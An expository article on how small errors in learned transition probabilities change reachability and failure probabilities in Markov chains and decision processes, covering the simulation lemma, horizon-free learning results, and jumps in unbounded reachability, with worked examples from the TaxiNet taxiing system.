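# How small errors in transition probabilities change long-horizon reachability probabilities

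## Markov chains, reachability probabilities and learned transition models

A Markov chain models a system that moves at random from state to state, where the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. A reachability probability is the chance that the system, starting from a given state, ever enters a chosen set of states. If the chosen states are failures (a collision, an airplane off its taxiway), the reachability probability is a failure probability. Researchers have used Markov models to analyse systems such as airbags, pacemakers and satellites, and technical standards for safety-critical systems specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025).

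A program called a probabilistic model checker does the calculation. The user supplies a Markov model and a formally stated property, and the program returns either the probability itself, to a guaranteed precision, or a yes or no answer to whether the probability is below a given threshold (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). The guarantee covers the arithmetic but not whether the numbers in the model are correct.

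Some transition probabilities are known exactly, such as a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) gives an example that combines known and measured probabilities, the Zeroconf protocol, which a new device uses to choose a network address. The chance of choosing an address already in use is the number of connected devices divided by the number of addresses. The chance of losing a message has to be measured, and it changes with network load, noise and temperature. Because the model includes a measured number, Su and Rosenblum call the computed probability merely a "referential" result, from which the actual probability may deviate.

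Suppose a model checker computes a system's failure probability from transition probabilities that were estimated from observations, each to within a small error. The resulting error in the failure probability can grow with the number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, even arbitrarily small errors in the transition probabilities can change the failure probability from 0 to 1.

### An airplane on a taxiway

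Boeing's experimental system for steering airplanes along a taxiway uses a neural network, TaxiNet, to estimate the airplane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a camera picture. A controller then steers the airplane using these estimates. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) wanted to calculate the probability that the airplane strays more than 8 metres from the centre line, and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees. Nobody can write down a Markov chain for a camera and a deep network in changing weather, so the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, grouped the positions into five classes and the headings into three, and counted how often the network assigned images from each true class to each possible class.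 Of 2,101 images with the airplane turned left, the network classified 2,010 correctly, 91 as straight and none as turned right, so the model's row for a left heading gives probabilities of 0.957 for left, 0.043 for straight and 0.0 for right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues combined this table with a simple model of the airplane's motion and the controller's rules, and used the model checker PRISM to compute the failure probability over N steps. For N = 30, this took less than a tenth of a second per query. They write that their estimates "lack statistical guarantees", so they used another tool, FACT, to convert the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability. With a two-hour time limit, they got no further than N = 4 with FACT, and only by leaving out every transition that never occurred in their data.

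Many analyses make no allowance for estimation error in their transition probabilities. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, discuss an earlier model of a perception system whose developers fitted the probabilities to data without this allowance. They warn that such a model could lead to a false positive verdict, in which the system passes although it should not.

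### States, policies and goal sets

A Markov chain has a finite set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. These distributions are the rows of the transition matrix, so each row sums to 1. The support of the chain is the set of transitions with positive probability, and p_min is the smallest of these probabilities. An absorbing state transitions to itself with probability 1.

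A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain by offering one or more actions in each state, each with its own row of transition probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the whole history of the run or, in the simplest case, only the current state. Under a policy of this simplest kind, the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Volk and colleagues describe a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state. The failure probability in an MDP depends on the policy, so a safety analysis that must hold for every policy uses the maximum failure probability over all policies.

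The goal set G contains the states whose reachability we want to measure. In safety verification, these are usually failure states. Unbounded reachability is the event that the run ever enters G, and bounded reachability is the event that it does so within H steps, where H is the horizon. Temporal logics such as PCTL and LTL can express these events and others built from them. "Eventually a failure" is reachability, "never a failure" is a safety property, and one can also require that something happen infinitely often. Katoen's *Model Checking Meets Probability* shows that in a finite Markov chain even "infinitely often" reduces to reachability, because almost every run eventually enters a closed group of states and then visits all of them infinitely often.

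### The equations for a reachability probability

Let h(s) be the probability of ever entering G from state s. If s lies in G, then h(s) = 1. If no path leads from s to G, then h(s) = 0. For the remaining states, which are transient (a run leaves them for good sooner or later), look one step ahead. Either the next step enters G, with some probability b(s), or it leads to another state t, from which the chance is h(t). Let Q be the block of the transition matrix that holds the probabilities of moving from one transient state to another. Then

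h = Qh + b.

This is a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, h = (I − Q)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. Any standard method for linear equations will find it.

The solution is unique because the states that cannot reach G have been set aside. For a non-failing state that always returns to itself, the same equation becomes h = h, which every number satisfies, although the right value is 0. In general, the reachability probability is the least non-negative solution. To see why, suppose we start with the guess h = 0 for every state outside G and repeatedly replace h by Qh + b, where Q and b now cover all states outside G. After k replacements, the guess equals the probability of entering G within k steps, so it rises towards the probability of ever entering G, which is the sum b + Qb + Q²b + … that Su and Rosenblum also use. Any non-negative solution is at least as large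 as the initial guess 0. Each replacement preserves this order and leaves the solution unchanged, so the solution is also at least as large as the limit. Stopping after H replacements gives the bounded probability.

The set of states that can reach G depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, so a single missing transition can change this set.

For an example to solve by hand, take a machine with three working conditions: good (1), worn (2) and critical (3). A good machine stays good with probability 0.8, becomes worn with 0.1, and goes into safe retirement with 0.1. A worn one returns to good with 0.5, stays worn with 0.3, and becomes critical with 0.2. A critical one returns to worn with 0.5 and fails with 0.5. The equations are

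h₁ = 0.8h₁ + 0.1h₂
h₂ = 0.5h₁ + 0.3h₂ + 0.2h₃
h₃ = 0.5h₂ + 0.5.

The top line gives h₁ = h₂/2. Substituting this into the middle line gives 0.45h₂ = 0.2h₃, so h₂ = (4/9)h₃. The bottom line then becomes h₃ = (2/9)h₃ + 0.5, which gives h₃ = 9/14, h₂ = 2/7 and h₁ = 1/7. The probability that a good machine will eventually fail is therefore about 0.143.

The same machine fails within three steps with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. The other 93 percent of the failure risk comes from longer runs, which stay in some condition for at least one extra step or return to a better one before failing. Longer runs use the same few transition probabilities, and any errors in them, more often.

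### Learning the transitions by counting

The usual way to learn a Markov chain is frequency estimation, which estimates the probability of moving from s to t as the number of observed moves from s to t divided by the number of observed moves out of s. Each row of the transition matrix is estimated separately, so learning a chain with k states means estimating k distributions independently (*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, 2026). Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention Markov models learned from professional football event data, US Supreme Court transcripts and the logs of a phone app with thousands of users.

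An unobserved transition gets an estimated probability of 0. In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025), the chain is learned from a single run, so it has only the transitions of that run. If the run stops in a state it has just entered for the first time, the result is not a Markov chain, because the last state has no outgoing probabilities.

An estimated transition probability can easily be zero, as it was for TaxiNet. The network placed the airplane slightly right of the centre line in four of the 2,693 images where it was slightly left. Păsăreanu and colleagues also built a version with a run-time guard, which discards images on which the network is likely to err. None of the 2,168 images of this class that remained had that mistake, so the corresponding transition has probability 0.0 in the guarded model. The guard may catch every such image, but these counts are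 not enough to establish that. If the mistake were as frequent as before, it would still be absent from 2,168 independent images about one time in twenty-five, and if it were half as frequent, about one time in five.

How much it matters to set unobserved transitions to zero depends on the rest of the chain. In the one comparison that Păsăreanu and colleagues could complete, for the heading failure over three steps, the confidence interval hardly changed when they put those transitions back. This was probably partly because the chain could reach failure in other ways. The network never mistook a left-turned airplane for a right-turned one, but it made the opposite mistake in 211 of 1,972 images, and under the controller's rules that mistake can also turn the airplane too far. The result would be very different in a chain where the unobserved transition was the only way to fail.

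More data of the same kind would not correct every error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet counts for bright and dark conditions. For one position of the airplane, the network was right in 475 bright images and 125 dark ones, and its most common mistake in the dark occurred in 39 bright images and 765 dark ones. Transition probabilities estimated from daylight images would be wrong at dusk, however many images were counted.

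### Measuring the error in a row

Two measures of error in transition probabilities are common. The row error ε is the largest total-variation distance between a true row and its estimate, over all states and, in an MDP, all actions. The total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. (Su and Rosenblum leave out the half, so their distances are twice as large.) The ratio error r is the smallest number such that every estimated probability is at most 1 + r times the true one, and vice versa. A same-support perturbation changes the probabilities without adding or removing possible transitions. If the supports differ, there is no finite ratio error, because no factor turns 0 into a positive number.

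The row for an airplane slightly left of the centre line shows how much these measures can differ. We can see this by treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and moving four of the 2,693 images from one column to another.

| | read as centre | slightly left | far left | slightly right | row error | ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed counts | 1,686 | 992 | 11 | 4 | | |
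| Four moved from centre to slightly left | 1,682 | 996 | 11 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.004 |
| Four moved from far left to centre | 1,690 | 992 | 7 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.57 |
| Four moved from slightly right to centre | 1,690 | 992 | 11 | 0 | 0.0015 | not finite |

The row error is the same in each case, but the ratio error goes from less than half a percent to 57 percent to no finite value, depending on how small the affected entry originally was. The small entry matters here because an airplane that is left of the line, but seems to be right of it and heading straight, gets a command to turn further left.

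Rounding alone can produce a small row error but a large ratio error. For example, four images in 2,693 give a probability of 0.00149, which the published PRISM code rounds to 0.001. For the whole row, the row error is 0.0009 and the ratio error is about 0.49.

A ratio error of r implies a row error of at most r. Conversely, a row error of ε means that no single entry is off by more than ε, so if the support is the same and ε is smaller than p_min, the ratio error is at most ε/(p_min − ε). This second bound is useful only when every possible transition is fairly likely, because it grows without limit as p_min approaches ε.

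### Three small chains

Much of what can go wrong already shows in chains small enough to work out on paper.

The leak chain has a state that it stays in with probability 1 − ε and leaves for failure with probability ε. Its counterpart never leaves the corresponding state.

The two-exit chain has a state with a self-loop of probability 1 − 2τ and a transition of probability τ to each of two absorbing states, one of which is the goal.

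The gambler's-ruin chain has states 0 to 2n. States 0 and 2n are absorbing, and one of them is the goal. From every other state, the chain moves up or down by one, each with probability 1/2.

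## How error grows with a finite horizon: the simulation lemma

If every row of an estimated chain has a row error of at most ε, the probability of entering the goal set within H steps differs between the true and estimated chains by at most Hε. The proof involves running both chains at once on shared randomness.

### Running both chains together

We start the two chains in the same state and compare their rows for that state. For each possible next state, we take the smaller of the two probabilities. These smaller numbers add up to 1 minus the total-variation distance between the rows, which is at least 1 − ε. For example, if the true row gives 0.957 for left and 0.043 for straight, and the estimated row gives 0.950 and 0.050, the sum is 0.950 + 0.043 = 0.993. With probability equal to the sum, we move both chains to the same next state, choosing it in proportion to the smaller numbers.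 Otherwise, we move each chain according to the remaining probability in its own row. In the example, the true chain then moves to left and the estimated chain to straight.

Each chain, taken by itself, still follows its own transition probabilities. But while the chains are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. Probabilists call this construction a coupling.

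After H steps, the chains have never parted with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. In that case they have visited the same states, so either both have entered the goal set or neither has. The two reachability probabilities therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

The argument doesn't rely on any special property of reachability, so the bound holds for any event determined by the first H steps. It also holds in a Markov decision process, because the two runs have the same history until they diverge, and a policy therefore picks the same action in both until then. The same bound holds for every policy, so it also limits the error in the maximum failure probability over all policies.

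Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the same bound by tracking how much two distributions overlap. They contrast this approach with the more common proof, which adds another ε to the distance at every step. That sum grows past 1, although the total-variation distance between two distributions never exceeds 1.

The leak chain attains the bound exactly. The true chain moves to failure with probability ε at each step and the estimated chain never does, so the failure probabilities within H steps are 1 − (1 − ε)^H and 0. For ε = 0.001:

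| Horizon H | Difference in failure probability | Hε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00996 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 5 |

Because of this example, no bound that uses only ε and H can be better than 1 − (1 − ε)^H. If you know only that a chain's row error is at most 0.001, you can guarantee its failure probability to within 0.01 for at most ten steps.

Errors of a few tenths of a percentage point are realistic. In the TaxiNet data, the 0.957 frequency of reading a left heading correctly is based on 2,101 images, so its standard error is about 0.0044. If every row of a chain had an error of that size, the failure probability over 30 steps could be off by up to 0.12.

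### Total reward and the simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions that earn reward, the usual quantity of interest is the value of a policy, meaning its expected total reward. The simulation lemma limits the error in this value when the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on exploration. As Lobel and Parr point out, the original version assumed a limit on the error in each single transition probability, and later authors replaced this with a limit on the error in a whole row. The difference matters in large models because, if each of the k entries in a row is off by at most a, the row error can be as large as ka/2.

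The coupling also proves the simulation lemma. Suppose that each step yields a known reward between 0 and 1, depending on the state and the action. By step t, the two chains have parted with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is at most tε. Until they part, they collect the same rewards. Afterwards, one may collect 1 at every step while the other collects 0. The expected difference in reward at step t is therefore at most tε, and over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1 it adds up to at most

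ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2,

or roughly H²ε/2. The growth is quadratic because a longer horizon has two effects. The chains get more chances to part, and an early parting costs reward for more steps.

Summing 1 − (1 − ε)^t instead of tε gives the sharper bound H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε, which Lobel and Parr also derive. For ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, this is 368 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 499.5 from the quadratic formula. The leak chain attains the sharper bound if it earns a reward of 1 for each step that starts before failure. It then earns 632 on average, while the chain that never fails earns 1,000.

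### Quadratic or linear growth

Some sources describe the simulation lemma as quadratic in the horizon, and others describe it as linear. Both descriptions usually refer to discounted reward, which weights a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of the horizon.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the lemma with 1/(1 − γ)² and write that the error grows quadratically. They give this as the reason why some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the growth "linear-in-horizon" and the best one can hope for in general. Here are the two bounds for a known reward function, with their row distances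 converted to ε:

| | Luo and colleagues | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the error in value | γεR_max/(1 − γ)² | 2εV_max/(1 − γ) |
| Unit of value | R_max, the largest reward in one step | V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), the largest total reward |
| Growth with 1/(1 − γ) | quadratic | linear |

Substituting R_max/(1 − γ) for V_max turns Jiang's bound into the survey's, apart from a factor of about 2, so the two are consistent. The survey's bound is in units of one step's reward, while Jiang's is a share of the largest possible total. Similarly, with a finite horizon, an error of H²ε/2 out of a total of H is a relative error of Hε/2.

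A reachability probability is also an expected total reward, if the reward is 1 when the run first enters the goal set and 0 at every other step. Because this total never exceeds 1, however long the run, the coupling bound applies directly and grows only linearly with the horizon. Using the quadratic bound for a failure probability would overstate the error by a factor of about H/2.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the linear version in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. They study AI systems that write machine-learning programs and try to predict how well a program will score without running it. They show that if the predictor imitates a run in H stages, each with a total variation error of at most ε, and the final score lies between 0 and 1, then the imitation adds an error of at most min{1, Hε} to the expected score.

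Jiang derives his bound from an exact formula, whose counterpart for reachability is useful for seeing where the error comes from. Let ĥ_k(s) be the estimated chain's probability of entering the goal set from s within k steps. Let P and P̂ be the true and estimated transition probabilities, and let s_t be the true chain's state after t steps. The estimated reachability probability minus the true one is the sum, over t = 0, …, H − 1, of the average of

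Σ (P̂(s_t, s′) − P(s_t, s′)) ĥ_{H−t−1}(s′),

where Σ runs over all next states s′ and the average is over runs of the true chain. (Runs that have entered the goal set contribute nothing further.) Each of the H terms is at most ε in size, which gives Hε again. But a term can be much smaller. It is zero if the run has reached a state from which it cannot enter the goal set in either chain, and it is small if all the likely next states are about equally dangerous. An error that moves probability from one harmless state to another does no damage.

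### The tight bound for discounted reward

With discounting, the coupling argument gives the limit

Σ γ^t (1 − (1 − ε)^t) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

where t runs from 0 to infinity and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over a common denominator, this becomes

γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

The formula above agrees with Lobel and Parr's theorem, which gives the bound 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)). The theorem allows an error ε_R in the rewards and measures the distance between rows by the sum of absolute differences, so ε_T = 2ε. Setting ε_R = 0 gives this formula.

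They also show that the bound is tight, using two states with rewards 1 and 0. Both states are absorbing in one model, while in the other the state with reward 1 leaks to the state with reward 0 with probability ε per step. The second model is the leak chain with rewards added. Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the leak has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε).

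The older bound, γε/(1 − γ)², has 1 − γ where the tight one has 1 − γ(1 − ε). The two nearly agree when ε is much smaller than 1 − γ, and the older bound is the best possible one of the form "constant times ε". For larger errors, it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. For example, if γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the older bound is 198, which is vacuous because the largest possible value is 100, while the tight bound is 66.4. The tight bound also grows sublinearly in ε, so doubling ε to 0.04 raises it only to 79.8.

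An error of 66 out of 100 is still very large. The tighter bound no longer gives impossible values, but it doesn't make a model with this row error reliable over a hundred steps.

### Errors from random sampling partly cancel

All these bounds assume the worst arrangement of errors that ε allows. Errors in probabilities estimated from counts usually do less harm. If a transition has probability p and is estimated from n observations, the estimate is typically off by about √(p/n), so rarer transitions have smaller absolute errors. The errors in each row also sum to zero, because the true and estimated probabilities both sum to 1.

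Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the resulting cancellation with a state that has two equally likely next states. To put numbers to their example, suppose the horizon is 10,000 and 10,000 observations give estimates of 0.505 and 0.495. Here Hε = 50, so the coupling bound is useless. In a run that makes each move 5,000 times, the estimated model overstates the probability of the 5,000 moves to the first state by a factor of 1.01^5,000, or about 4 × 10²¹. It understates the probability of the other 5,000 by almost as much, so its probability for the whole run is 0.61 times the true one. Most runs are slightly unbalanced, which typically raises or lowers this ratio by a factor of less than 3. With a hundred times as many observations, the typical error in the estimates falls to 0.0005 and the ratio for the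 balanced run is 0.995.

This works only if both moves are common. In the leak chain, no frequent opposite error cancels the missing leak. Li and colleagues set aside the runs that use very rare transitions, and argue that these runs have little total probability if the transitions are rare enough compared with 1/H. A leak of exactly 1/H is not rare enough, since it causes failure within H steps about 63 percent of the time. With 1,000 observations, there is a 37 percent chance of never seeing a leak of 0.001. With 100,000 observations, the estimated leak would typically be off by 0.0001, and the estimated failure probability over 1,000 steps by about 0.037.

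### The total-variance argument

Variance gives another way to see the cancellation, which *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) uses for total reward. For reachability, the relevant quantity is the probability, updated at each step, that a run enters the goal set before the horizon. It starts at some value q, rises when the run moves to a more dangerous state, falls when it moves to a safer one, and ends at 1 or 0. Given the past, the expected change at each step is zero, because the current probability is the average of the possible probabilities one step later. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome, q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 whatever the horizon.

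Suppose we have n observations of each row. At a step where the variance is v, the error in the row typically contributes about √(v/n) to the error in the reachability probability. The variances along a run add up to at most 1/4 on average, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their square roots add up to at most √H/2. The total error is then about √(H/n)/2, compared with H/(2√n) if v could be 1/4 at every step. If the data come from K runs that each use the same row about H times, then n = KH and the error is about 1/(2√K), which does not depend on H. With S states the same calculation gives √(S/K)/2.

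This sketch covers one fixed policy and treats ĥ as if it did not come from the same data as the transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues must handle estimated values and policies that change during learning. They bound the total variance of the values by the square root of the total variance of their squares, plus smaller terms, then repeat the step for fourth powers, eighth powers and so on. Each total is at most H, and taking about log₂H square roots reduces H to a constant. The resulting bound has a few extra factors of log H.

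### Horizon-free learning

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes (runs of H steps) needed to learn a good policy must grow polynomially with H, even if the total reward per episode is at most 1. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* with an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only as a power of log H. They round all transition probabilities and rewards to a grid whose spacing shrinks polynomially with H, and keep one optimal policy for each model on the grid. The worst-case perturbation bound implies that one of these policies is nearly optimal in the true system. The number of policies grows polynomially with H, but they can all be evaluated from shared data, and the number of episodes this requires grows only with the logarithm of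 the number of policies.

Li and colleagues then removed the logarithm, but the number of episodes required grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) replaced the exponential with a polynomial. The latest improvement is *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With S states and A actions, its algorithm's total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes is of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms that do not involve H.

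The leading term is as good as possible, but the other term is 800 million with ten states and two actions, and √(SAK) only reaches that size after about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes. The corresponding term in the 2020 bound by Zhang, Ji and Du is S²A, or 200, times logarithms, and log H is only about 14 for a horizon of a million. Judged by these formulas, the older algorithm is the better choice for any horizon that someone is likely to use, even though its bound grows with log H.

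These results apply to bounded reachability, because a reward of 1 on first entering the goal set satisfies the condition that the total reward is at most 1. Li and colleagues estimate the values of all policies from the same data, so their result covers the largest failure probability as well as the smallest. Without the condition on total reward, the number of episodes needed again grows with the horizon. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) converts an earlier guarantee from a total reward of at most 1 to a reward of up to 1 per step, and the converted bound contains a factor of H². This factor arises because an accuracy of a on a scale from 0 to H corresponds to a/H on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the accuracy.

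However, the "horizon-free" theorems are stated in terms of episodes, and longer episodes contain more data. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of individual observations at least proportional to H, so the theorems don't extend to an unlimited horizon. They also require the transition probabilities to be the same at every step. Zhou and colleagues write that if these probabilities can change from step to step, a dependence on √H is unavoidable in general.

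The accuracy a is also absolute, which is a serious limitation when failures are rare. To estimate a failure probability near one in a million, we would need a to be about 10⁻⁶. With S = 10 states and A = 2 actions, the leading term in the number of episodes, SA/a², is then 2 × 10¹³.

For a single policy that we can safely run in the real system, we don't need these theorems to estimate the probability of reaching the goal set. We can run K episodes and use the fraction that reach it, which has a standard error of at most 1/(2√K) whatever the horizon. The theorems give similar accuracy for policies that nobody has run. They mostly concern algorithms that also decide which data to collect, but *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reports a horizon-free result for data collected in advance, provided that there are finitely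 many candidate models.

These results also don't help someone who receives a finished model and a row error without knowing how the errors arose. If we know only that ε = 0.001, the true system may be the leak chain, and the failure probability over 1,000 steps may be 0.632 instead of 0.

### Choosing a policy on the wrong model

So far we have used the same policy in both models. Often, though, we use the estimated model to choose a policy. We compute the one with the lowest estimated failure probability and then use it in the real system. Suppose that for every policy, the estimated and true failure probabilities differ by at most e. The safest policy's estimated failure probability is then at most e above its true one. The chosen policy has an estimate at least as low, and its true failure probability is at most e above that estimate. Its true failure probability is therefore at most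 2e above that of the safest policy. Lobel and Parr give this argument for total reward, and for reachability within H steps we can set e = 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

The factor of 2 is needed because the actual loss can come close to 2e. Suppose a system has two actions, one that never leads to failure and one that leads to failure with probability 0.0002 per step. An estimated model with a row error of 0.0001 may give both actions a failure probability of 0.0001 per step, so that they appear equally safe. Choosing the wrong one for 1,000 steps raises the true failure probability from 0 to 0.181, while the limit 2e is 0.190. Lee and colleagues note that the choice is still the best one if the true values of the two best options differ by more than 2e.

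The argument needs an e that holds for every policy. The coupling bound holds for every policy, but a confidence interval for one policy chosen in advance does not. If many policies have about the same true failure probability, a search for the one with the lowest estimate is likely to select a policy whose failure probability the model underestimates.

Li and colleagues face a related problem with rarely visited states. A policy may visit such a state far more often in the estimated model than in the real system, where there were few observations for estimating the state's transition probabilities. The policy's estimated value can then be much too high. To avoid this, they give each policy its lowest value across all models compatible with the data. For a failure probability, the equivalent is to use the highest probability across those models.

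## Why unbounded reachability can jump under an arbitrarily small error

For every positive ε, the finite-horizon bound 1 − (1 − ε)^H approaches 1 as H grows, so it is vacuous for the probability that a run ever fails. The leak chain shows that no bound based on ε alone can be tighter. The chain never fails if the leak is 0, but any positive leak makes it fail with probability 1, because the probability of surviving H steps falls to 0 as H grows.

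*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses this pair of chains as a counterexample. Chatterjee asks whether the best winning probability a player can guarantee in a random system where two players choose moves changes continuously with the transition probabilities. In the example, a run wins if it visits the second state infinitely often, which is the same as reaching that state because the run can never leave it. The largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities is ε, but the winning probabilities differ by 1 for every positive ε. Neither player has a choice to make, so the jump comes from the chain itself. Chatterjee also proves that the winning probability is continuous if the perturbation keeps the support the same, and the example shows that continuity can fail without this condition.

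### The order of the limits

The failure probability within H steps, 1 − (1 − ε)^H, depends on two numbers. If we hold H fixed and let ε go to 0, it goes to 0. If we hold ε fixed and let H go to infinity, it goes to 1. The two limits therefore do not commute:

lim (H → ∞) lim (ε → 0) [1 − (1 − ε)^H] = 0

lim (ε → 0) lim (H → ∞) [1 − (1 − ε)^H] = 1.

If ε goes to 0 while H grows as c/ε for some constant c > 0, the reachability probability tends to 1 − e^(−c), which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on c.

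In a finite chain, the probability of entering the goal set within a fixed number of steps H cannot jump, because it is a sum of products of at most H transition probabilities and is therefore continuous in them. But it can be very steep. In the leak chain, its slope at ε = 0 is H, and the curve approaches a step function as H grows.

The same problem can arise even when the transition probabilities are right. Many programs used value iteration, which repeatedly replaces a guess h with Qh + b, and stopped when the guess changed by less than a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶. In a leak chain with ε = 10⁻⁷, the first round changes the guess by only 10⁻⁷, so such a program would stop and return 10⁻⁷ instead of 1. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, note that the most widely used model checkers could return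 arbitrarily wrong results before researchers developed versions of value iteration with guaranteed precision. Even those versions can't correct for a transition that is missing from the model.

### Which sets of states a run can leave

A set of states is closed if no transition leads out of it. The starting state of the leak chain forms a closed set only when there is no leak. With a leak, Q is the single number 1 − ε and b is ε, so the formula h = (I − Q)⁻¹b gives h = (1/ε) × ε = 1. Here ε is the chance of failing in one step and 1/ε is the expected number of steps spent in the state, so their product stays at 1 as ε shrinks. At ε = 0, I − Q is 0 and has no inverse.

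A new transition does not always cause a jump. The machine from the first section starts in good condition and eventually fails with probability 1/7. Suppose a good machine can also break down completely with probability 0.0001 per step, and we reduce its probability of retiring by the same amount. The machine spends 8.57 steps in good condition on average, so its failure probability rises by 0.000857, from 0.1429 to 0.1437.

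Suppose instead that a retired machine returns to service, in critical condition, with probability 0.0001 per step. Retirement is then no longer a closed set. Every retired machine eventually returns, and may retire and return again, until it fails. The failure probability jumps from 1/7 to 1, even though the row error is 0.0001 in both cases.

The difference follows from the equations for h. If the transition probabilities of a sequence of chains approach those of the true chain, their equations approach the true chain's equations, and any limit of their reachability probabilities must solve the true equations. If the true equations have only one solution, the reachability probabilities must converge to it. A jump is possible only if there are several solutions, which requires a closed set outside the goal set. If retired machines stay retired in every model, we can fix h = 0 for them, and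 the rest of the solution is unique. If the perturbed models let them return, h can no longer be fixed at 0 in those models. The true chain's equation for the retired state is h = h, which any value satisfies, so the jump is from h = 0 to another solution.

The value that the reachability probability jumps to depends on the relative sizes of the leaks. If a state moves to failure with probability a, moves to safety with probability b, and otherwise stays put, it eventually fails with probability a/(a + b), which has no limit as a and b both go to 0. In the two-exit chain, a = b = τ, so the failure probability is 1/2 for every positive τ. With a = 10⁻⁹ and b = 3 × 10⁻⁹, it is 1/4. Changing only b to 0 makes it 1, and changing only a to 0 makes it 0. These last three chains are all within a row error of 4 × 10⁻⁹ of a chain that never moves.

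### Missed transitions and spurious transitions

Frequency estimation can miss a rare transition to failure. The leak of 0.001, for example, has a 37 percent chance of never occurring in 1,000 observations. If it doesn't occur, the estimated model contains no path to failure, and the model checker returns a failure probability of exactly 0, although the real system is certain to fail eventually. Higher numerical precision wouldn't change this answer.

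Smoothing can cause the opposite error. To avoid estimates of 0, analysts sometimes add a small count to every transition before they calculate the frequencies. Suppose a safe state never leads anywhere else, and we have watched it for a million steps. If we add one imaginary observation of staying and one of failing, the estimated leak is 1 in 1,000,002 and the estimated probability of eventual failure is 1. The model's expected time to failure is about a million steps, but this number only reflects how long we watched.

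Smoothing every row is worse, because it lets every state reach every other. The probability of eventually entering any goal set then becomes 1 from every starting state, whatever the data. In the two-exit chain, the run can leave the safe absorbing state, so the probability of eventually reaching the failure state rises from 1/2 to 1. An analyst can prevent this by smoothing only the physically possible transitions, but must know which ones those are.

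A missed transition makes an unsafe system look safe, while a spurious one may lead us to reject a safe system. More data also affects the two errors differently. If the true system has a leak and we keep visiting the state, we will almost surely observe the leak eventually, and from then on the estimated failure probability is 1. We cannot know in advance when this will happen, and we cannot rule out a leak just because a long record doesn't contain one. The smoothed estimate for the safe state, in contrast, stays wrong however many observations we make, because the estimated leak created by the imaginary count shrinks as the data grow but never reaches 0.

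The missed leak can be corrected this way because a reachability probability can only jump upwards from its value in the true chain. For a long enough horizon H, the true chain's probability of entering the goal set within H steps is almost its unbounded probability. This bounded probability is continuous in the transition probabilities, so it is nearly the same in any chain close enough to the true one. The unbounded probability in that nearby chain is at least as high as its bounded probability.

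### End components in Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, whether a run can leave a set of states also depends on the policy. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in each, where those actions never lead out of the set and can take a run from any state in it to any other. A policy can keep a run in an end component forever by using only those actions. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that perturbations that leave the support unchanged cannot change which end components exist.

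For a small example, consider a machine with two actions. "Wait" leaves it in its current state. "Shut down" destroys it with probability 0.01 and otherwise puts it in a safe state for good. Now let waiting leak to failure with probability ε. The failure probabilities are:

| | No leak | Any positive leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for ever | 0 | 1 |
| Shut down at once | 0.01 | 0.01 |
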